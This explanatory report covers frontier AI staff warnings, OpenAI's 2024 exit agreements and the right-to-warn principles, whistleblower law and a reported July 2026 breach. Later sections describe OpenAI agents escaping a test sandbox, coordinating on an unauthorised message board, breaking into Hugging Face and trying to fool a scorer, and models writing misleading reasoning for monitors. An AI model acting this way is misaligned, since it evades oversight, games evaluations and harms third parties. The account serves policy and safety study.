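# What AI companies owe when their own researchers warn of catastrophe: self-governance and regulation compared

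## Who is warning, about what, and to whom

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. There are few of them, partly because entry is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that trains such models and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

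Since 2024, and in far greater numbers in 2026, current and former employees of AI companies have warned that their own work could cause grave harm. Some of these warnings go only to a manager, while others have reached tens of millions of people.

Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found the field, left the same company in May 2023. In 2024, several prominent staff quit OpenAI, and 13 people, most of them current or former employees of frontier companies, signed a public letter about what The Spokesman-Review summarised as grave risks to humanity. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees across the industry, by Fortune's count (2026), asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development.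 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September, and Vie McCoy had left OpenAI by early December.

### What they are afraid of

The warnings concern different dangers, and a remedy for one may do little for another. The most familiar danger is misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm they could not otherwise have done. The evidence for misuse is fairly concrete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also records that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon.

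Loss of control, by contrast, can happen without a malicious user. The same report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It concluded, from evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The break-in was much smaller than the scenario the report defines, but it makes the report's conclusion look dated.

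Staff who worry about control usually point to two features of how companies train and supervise models. Mills (2026) described both in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and receives a reward for passing tests. A more capable model is also better at finding ways to collect the reward without doing the task, which can include getting round a safety rule. The second is a loss of monitorability, which is people's ability to tell what a system is doing and why. Researchers have relied on models writing out their reasoning step by step, so that a person or another program can catch trouble early. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes omit this reasoning or write a misleading version that satisfies the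 monitor. The sources are unnamed and the tests unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

Another worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human involvement. If this accelerates work on capabilities and work on safety does not keep up, a company could end up with a system far beyond its means of control before anyone has decided to build one. The companies are openly working towards automated research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028.

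Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reproduced posts in which Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arising from recursive self-improvement, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. According to Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा*, a report in Hindi, McCoy does not think extinction is the most likely outcome and expects instead that people may survive under the rule of machines, with no say in their future.

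The phrase "catastrophic risk" has to cover mass death, very large damage, and a permanent loss of human control. SB 53 sets a much lower threshold. It counts a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user. Much of what staff fear would exceed that threshold many millions of times over, but the definition also covers many incidents far less severe than human extinction.

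### The routes a warning can take

The least dramatic warnings are internal, such as a memo, a message to an executive or a question at a staff meeting. After Coxon resigned, employees urged top executives at their companies to pause development until proper safeguards existed, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. A manager can order another test or postpone a launch the same afternoon, which no regulator can do. But the same manager is often responsible for meeting the launch date, and also has power over the employee's pay and job. Punishing someone for raising a concern, by dismissal, demotion or loss of pay, is retaliation, but whether it has occurred is often disputed.

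Timnit Gebru co-led Google's work on AI ethics and co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google asked her to withdraw. According to Data Center Dynamics, she replied that she would not do so without further discussion and would otherwise resign after a suitable time. She also wrote to an internal mailing list accusing the company of paying lip service to diversity. Google told her it could not meet her conditions, accepted her resignation at once and cut off her accounts. Whether she resigned is disputed. She says Google fired her, while Jeff Dean, who ran the company's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign. Fortune (2020) reported both versions, and the two sides agree that the request to withdraw the paper came first. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest, MIT Technology Review (2020)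 reported. Although Gebru was not warning of human extinction, her case is relevant because a researcher's concern about her employer's own technology became, within days, an argument about her conduct.

The board sits above the managers, and its directors can overrule a chief executive. Some companies have a board safety committee that oversees safety decisions and sometimes has the power to delay a release. An employee who takes a warning to the board may find that directors already share the concern. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 and said that same week that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*).

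Outside evaluators can check claims that a board may have to take on trust. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. An embedded evaluator is an assessor with close to an employee's level of access. The company decides how much the evaluator sees, and the evaluator can report a danger but cannot order anyone to remove it. Staff who want advice from someone with no tie to their employer can use Third Opinion, a service run since late 2024 by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Karl Koch founded in Berlin (The Cognitive Revolution, *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*).

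A joint letter with a thousand signatories is hard to ignore, and its signatories are hard to punish, but a text that so many people will sign tends to be general. The signatories of the July 2026 statement included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so it was not simply a petition from workers to their bosses. The signatories wanted the government to act because no single company can bring about pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities grow at all the leading developers together.

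Public resignation reaches the widest audience and is the hardest kind of warning to repeat. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton, who had worked at Google since 2013, left so that he could speak freely, and that misuse by "bad actors" was among his chief concerns. DW quoted him as saying that Google had "acted very responsibly" and that he wanted to discuss the dangers without weighing the effect on the company. His warnings have since grown more urgent. In autumn 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he gave Congress "maybe a year" to act. Coxon was barely known and did accuse his employers, and Ghaffary counted more than 100 million views of his posts. People who resign can speak freely, unless they are bound by a non-disparagement agreement (a contract in which someone promises not to criticise a company), but they can no longer see what happens inside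 the company.

That is partly why the reaction to Coxon mattered as much as his departure. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that others had quit with similar warnings before, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind also spoke out under their own names while keeping their jobs.

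Disclosure to a public authority is the quietest of the external routes and the only one whose recipient may have legal power over the company. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, and the law protects only some of these disclosures. SB 53 covers certain employees of frontier developers who have reasonable cause to believe the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but the law does not list journalists as recipients.

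Staff also talk to journalists, usually anonymously. Their concerns have reached officials indirectly too. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described a report for the US government whose authors had gathered the private worries of people at leading companies. Anonymity protects sources but weakens their warnings, because officials cannot question someone they cannot identify. After Mills's article appeared, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear "directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

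### What insiders know that others do not

Frontier AI companies use their best systems internally before releasing them, sometimes for long periods, whereas in most industries the public encounters a dangerous product at about the time it goes on sale. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raised the possibility that these companies would one day keep their most advanced systems in-house permanently. By November 2026, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating that possibility, and Mills's sources described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on the market.

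These internal systems often run under looser rules as well. Kwon and Casper note that companies commonly use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They add that an internal model may be able to change experimental code or launch a training run, which no customer's chatbot can do. Regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. They have more access in older industries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

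Charnock and colleagues list what they think companies should disclose about models in internal use, which gives a good idea of what staff are, for now, best placed to know. The list includes how long the models run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get a model to fool its monitors. An employee can see that a review was hurried or a test left out, which a published safety document may not reveal. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that whistleblowing has proved particularly effective where one side holds most of the information, as in cases of corporate wrongdoing. The signatories of the 2024 letter said that, with so little regulation, accountability rested on insiders (Stars and Stripes, 2024).

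Insiders can still be wrong. They know more than outsiders about facts such as how a model behaved in a test last week, but they have no comparable advantage in predicting the next ten years. Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, Musk's estimate of up to 20% and Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" are judgements by well-informed people, and they do not describe the same event. Sceptics treat such talk as marketing, or as a bid for regulation that suits the leading firms. This suspicion is more plausible for an executive with a product to sell than for a junior researcher who gives up his job, and it does not settle whether a report about a particular test is true, which outsiders usually cannot find out.

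### Rules a company chooses and rules it cannot refuse

Self-governance means the rules, committees and outside checks that a company or industry chooses to adopt and can choose to change. Its main instrument is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, but still described AI risk management as largely voluntary. Companies know their own systems and can rewrite a policy in a week, whether because the technology has changed or because the policy has become inconvenient. Anthropic has removed its pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

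External regulation consists of legal duties that a public authority or a court enforces. In practice, it overlaps with self-governance. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if it does not. But the company decides most of what the framework contains, and may amend it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

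Under either kind of rule, somebody has to decide what to do when a warning arrives at a bad moment. Ethical leadership here means what executives do when safety would lose them money or position. Agreeing with the warning is weak evidence of it, because so many executives already agree. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. The Irish Times listed the obstacles: both companies were planning to sell shares to the public, both feared antitrust trouble if they agreed a slowdown between themselves, and Chinese competitors were close behind. Two months later an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more work on security.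 Such a delay is better evidence than an essay, but outsiders cannot tell how much better without knowing its length or cost.

Events since then have raised two questions. Does a company take on particular ethical obligations when its own staff warn it that its work could end in catastrophe? If so, how well does self-governance meet those obligations compared with outside regulation?

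## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 call for a right to warn

OpenAI's dispute with its safety researchers in 2024 grew out of a promise about computing power. On 5 July 2023 the company announced a team called Superalignment, which had four years to find a way for people to steer and control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that such systems could lead to human extinction, and it committed 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the work.

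Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never received anything close to that share. They said executives routinely refused when the team asked between quarterly reviews for chips beyond its ordinary budget. One said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Even if the sources were wrong about the amounts, the vagueness matters, because without a schedule or an agreed measure nobody could show on any given date that OpenAI had broken its promise.

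Company politics may explain part of the shortfall. Sutskever sat on the board that fired Sam Altman in November 2023. He soon said he regretted it, and he never came back to work after Altman's return. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute worsened after that, because nobody else on the team had the standing to argue for a larger share. One disagreed, saying the problem had existed from the start.

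Sutskever formally left in mid-May 2024, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI, a single system as smart as any person). Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." On 17 May he explained why in a series of posts, writing that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the compute for crucial research. The company then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other work.

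Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described a different approach to safety, with more weight on testing the models under development and less on theories about controlling future ones. A company can reasonably prefer that approach and reassign researchers to suit it. But Altman and Brockman did not answer Leike's complaint about resources, and OpenAI had set the 20% figure itself.

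### How the exit agreement worked

Few of the people who left OpenAI that spring explained why. On the day of Leike's posts, Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that one reason for their silence was a contract the company gave to departing staff.

The contract had force because much of an employee's expected income was equity, a share in the ownership of a private company then worth some $80 billion. Equity vests in stages, and staff generally regard the vested portion as theirs, like salary already in the bank. When someone left, however, OpenAI sent a letter saying they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Anyone who signed promised never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed.

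Piper's follow-up for Vox, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, described how the company pressured people to sign. In two cases, it gave them seven days. When people asked for more time to find a lawyer, company representatives resisted, and told one of them that not signing could affect their equity. Another former employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then said he would keep his shares but threatened to bar him from future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their shares. Shares he could not sell would be worth little in practice, but the company could still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity away.

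Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he wanted to be free to say so. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Exodus* (2024) that it made up 85% of his family's net worth. Most former employees who received the agreement did sign, Vox reported, and it is hard to blame them. Someone with a mortgage and no other savings would have had to give up most of what they owned to remain free to criticize the company, and the criticism might have changed nothing.

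The secrecy clause also made it hard for outsiders to interpret anyone's silence. A former employee who said nothing might have been content, discreet, or bound by a contract they could not mention. William Saunders, who had worked on Superalignment and resigned in February, answered "no comment" when people asked him why he left. After the story broke, readers of Mowshowitz's next post suggested that people in the field keep a dated public statement that they were under no secret agreement, and remove it if they ever signed one.

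Arguably, OpenAI had only taken a common practice too far. A person who drafts such agreements for a living told Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, that employees who receive equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause. But the same person thought a seven-day deadline was improper, and did not accept that a general "release of claims" could include a secret, lifelong duty to stay silent. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

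### What OpenAI said and what it changed

OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On 18 May Altman wrote that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, that he had not known about it, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

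The documents are hard to reconcile with those apologies. Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held the staff's equity. Those papers let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero at its sole discretion and decide who could take part in a sale. Both men may have signed without reading every clause. Fortune (2025), covering Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported that a former employee had accused Altman in an April 2025 court declaration of lying about what he had known. If Altman's own account is right, he did not know that his company, which had warned publicly of human extinction, was threatening departing safety researchers with the loss of their savings.

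On 23 May, according to CNBC, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. That assurance covered people in Kokotajlo's position. The company also promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees.

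Mowshowitz called this a large positive step but noted that a memo might not bind the company as a new contract would. He also noted that the memo did not mention tender offers, so OpenAI could still decide who could sell their equity. A spokesperson had told Vox that former employees could historically sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but that assurance does not specifically cover people who refuse to sign or who criticise the company.

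Kwon said OpenAI had been working to fix the problem as quickly as possible. Yet its chief operating officer had signed exit papers with similar language as late as 29 April, and the company did not issue a general release to former staff until six days after Piper's article. The correction depended on one employee's willingness to lose a large sum of money and on a journalist's access to leaked documents, neither of which a company can count as part of its self-governance.

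### The letter of June 2024

On 4 June Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Three prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

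The signatories said they believed in the potential benefits of AI. But they argued that the companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their systems and the weakness of their safeguards, had only weak duties to tell governments, and had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They said staff could provide this information, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the company they were worried about.

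Nor could they rely on the law. Ordinary whistleblower protection "focus[es] on illegal activity", as the signatories put it, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. An accountant who reports falsified books can point to the statute that her employer has broken. A researcher who thought in 2024 that a company was testing a dangerous model too hastily often had no such statute, because no law required the tests. (SB 53 and some proposed laws have since addressed part of this gap.) The signatories therefore asked the companies to commit themselves to four principles:

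1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay or equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise these concerns with the public too, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
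4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last of these is by far the most demanding, since the company would give up in advance its right to enforce some of its confidentiality agreements. The signatories softened it by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first. They did not specify who would decide that a process had failed. Leaving that decision to the employee alone would mean the company could not rely on any confidentiality agreement that touches on risk, while leaving it to the company would give employees very little protection.

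### The SEC complaint and the senators' questions

A group of OpenAI whistleblowers found a law that did apply to the company's contracts. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, they complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investment law and protects people who report violations. They argued that the contracts were illegal because they discouraged staff from going to the authorities, so they did not have to prove that AI was dangerous.

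A later letter to Altman, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2024), quoted four allegations: that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, that they could not disclose agreements that themselves contained violations, and that they had to waive the financial awards Congress had created to encourage whistleblowers. The complainants asked the SEC to investigate and to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI maintained it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators.

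On 22 July five senators, led by Brian Schatz, sent Altman 12 questions, which the Office of Senator Schatz (2024) published. Starting with the broken-off project, they asked whether OpenAI still planned to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what the figure was. They asked it to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements and to remove any other means of penalising critics, including the tender offers. They also pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked whether it followed the same rule itself.

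Kwon replied on 31 July. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan's summary of his letter, OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, which went further than the promise in May. It had told staff so in May and again in July. It had also opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" that spring, and its handbook now prohibited retaliation and stated that staff could report to any government agency.

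Warren and Trahan were not satisfied, and on 8 August they asked OpenAI how these arrangements worked in practice. They wanted to know how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, whether the company had disciplined anyone who used it, and whether the handbook or an employment contract would prevail if the two conflicted. These questions were more useful than asking whether a hotline existed, because a company can set one up and ignore every call. But OpenAI did not have to answer a letter from individual members of Congress. That October it published its whistleblowing policy, which none of its rivals had yet done. More than a year later, Transformer noted, OpenAI had still not committed to publishing figures on how often staff used its channels or what came of their reports.

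### Who has adopted the four principles

By late 2026, no frontier AI company had publicly committed itself to all four principles. Companies had made the most progress on non-disparagement, the issue that most damaged OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clauses, and Anthropic renounced their use in severance agreements in July 2024, according to *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's regular comparison of AI companies.

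Google DeepMind had a similar clause in some British contracts. The clause became public in October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that she was in principle forbidden to criticise the company for life. Andreas Kirsch, who had also left over the military work, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said he had raised it in a formal disclosure in September and nothing had changed. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, an executive then told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. The company removed the lifelong part for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged.

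British law already voids such a term where it would block a legally protected disclosure. One employee concluded in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". OpenAI's experience supports this, because most people signed even though the company says it never cancelled anyone's equity. Promising not to enforce a clause is therefore much weaker than deleting it.

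The record on anonymous reporting is more mixed. OpenAI has the Integrity Line, and its revised policy states that it cannot use the line's metadata to identify an anonymous caller (OpenAI, 2026). Staff may also go to government bodies without telling the company. But the policy does not provide for reports to an independent expert organisation, and staff have no direct route to the board, since the compliance team decides whether a safety concern reaches it. Anthropic's anonymous channel is for potential violations of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, *Voluntary Commitments*). The whistleblowing policy it published in December 2025 has the same scope, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called it partial for that reason. Someone who believes that Anthropic is following its framework, but that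 the framework is too weak, has to raise the matter elsewhere, for instance in the company's general forum for safety suggestions. The 2024 signatories had found much the same gap in the law.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had a policy but kept it private (*Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). California's SB 53 now requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, so such channels no longer depend entirely on companies' goodwill.

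AI companies tolerate more open criticism than they promise to. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger and OpenAI's Julie Steele kept their jobs after speaking out in 2026, which would have been hard to imagine when four OpenAI employees signed the 2024 letter anonymously. OpenAI's written policy protects internal debate and reports to the authorities but treats leaks to the media as misconduct. The limits of this tolerance are unclear, especially since OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for reasons that Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, considered weak and probably a pretext.

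No company is known to have accepted the principle of disclosure as a last resort. The closest provision is in an appendix to OpenAI's policy for staff in the European Union. Under it, an employee who goes public may be protected if an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. OpenAI included those terms because EU law provides for them, and it offers its American researchers nothing equivalent.

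### The case for keeping secrets

The companies have serious reasons to resist that last principle. OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it still prohibits except where the law protects the disclosure, partly because its technology bears on US national security. The five senators shared this worry and asked Altman how he would stop foreign adversaries from stealing OpenAI's models. A single employee may not know what a rival or a hostile state could learn from a document that looks harmless, and nobody can take back a leak. Transformer reported that executives also fear a broad right to disclose would make their companies unmanageable. According to The Information, OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did, however, publicly endorse SB 53.

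The letter's signatories had anticipated much of this. Their third principle exempts trade secrets and other intellectual property. Saunders defined trade secrets more exactly in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, as details of how a system works that would help another organisation replicate it and take away the company's advantage. Confidential information is a much larger category that includes, for example, internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give nobody a competitive edge. A company that cut a planned test from two weeks to three days would probably want to keep that confidential, but knowing it would not help a competitor build a model.

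Some cases fall on both sides of his line. An accurate account of how a model got past its security controls could warn the public but also help an attacker. The best recipient for such a warning is a regulator or an expert body that can examine the details without publishing them. Companies have been slowest to build this part of the anonymous process, and the need for secrecy is a good reason to build it.

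Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the agreement does not justify it. A lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI would have forbidden all of Leike's posts about priorities and computing power, even though they contained nothing that would help anyone copy a model.

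## The Hugging Face breach and the staff statement on pacing, July 2026

In 2024 the signatories of the right-to-warn letter mostly wanted to speak about things that had not happened yet. By July 2026 staff could point to a real, though limited, loss of control. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an intruder had entered part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to a large group of AI agents that had operated over a weekend without human direction and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not know whose model the agents used, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

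Five days later OpenAI admitted the agents were its own. OpenAI (2026) said it had been measuring how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The test, ExploitGym, requires a model to break into software. To find the limit of the models' ability, OpenAI had relaxed their usual refusals. The models got out of an environment that should have had no internet access, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and looked for them there. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

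OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cited Reuters' sources as saying that the company had no idea what had happened until after the attack was contained. The timeline OpenAI released in August fits the sources' account, since it puts the decisive security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

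In the same timeline, from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also admits that agents it intended to keep apart began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service in May, during training. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month, along with internet access that the agents should not have had. In early July the agents overloaded the service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Some employees had seen early signs of the problem about six weeks before, but this information had not reached the people deciding whether to continue. OpenAI does not suggest that anyone suppressed it.

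### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. At the attack's height, more than 90% of the agents then active on the board quickly joined in.

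The agents were trying to pass a test, and many of them had tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. In July OpenAI had said that the models were trying to get the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers by cheating, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to bypass, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

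OpenAI had told its models to hack, turned down their safeguards, set them impossible problems and contained them badly. Those conditions may help explain the breach, but the agents' written reasoning suggests it was more than an engineering failure and has wider implications. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, and went ahead because it would help the group.

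The investigation was narrow in scope. The investigators took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, but nearly all of the data came from a single week. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of the company's own inquiry (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, though the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their report therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did that week but very little about how well OpenAI's managers had done their jobs.

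### What came out afterwards

OpenAI itself disclosed several more incidents. On 28 July it added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. At the Black Hat security conference in August, it described message boards in training since May and a compromise of its own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reports that in mid-September OpenAI announced six more instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models.

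Outside researchers found another incident. In a letter to Sam Altman dated 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that they had discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, left over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known by June and cut off access. Blumenthal (2026) asked why the company had not disclosed this, whether it had withheld anything from METR and Redwood, and when its Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board, had learned of the breaches. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that from outside the breach looked like a big warning shot, "but internally, related incidents have been happening for a while."

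The Decoder reported that Anthropic had also disclosed incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes after reviewing their own records.

### What the staff statement asked for

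On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of several frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society might need more time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. Their only request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

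The signatories did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. They also did not say what level of danger should trigger pacing, describe the tools, or promise anything on behalf of their employers. A company could endorse the whole text without changing its immediate plans. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz thought this restraint was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to act.

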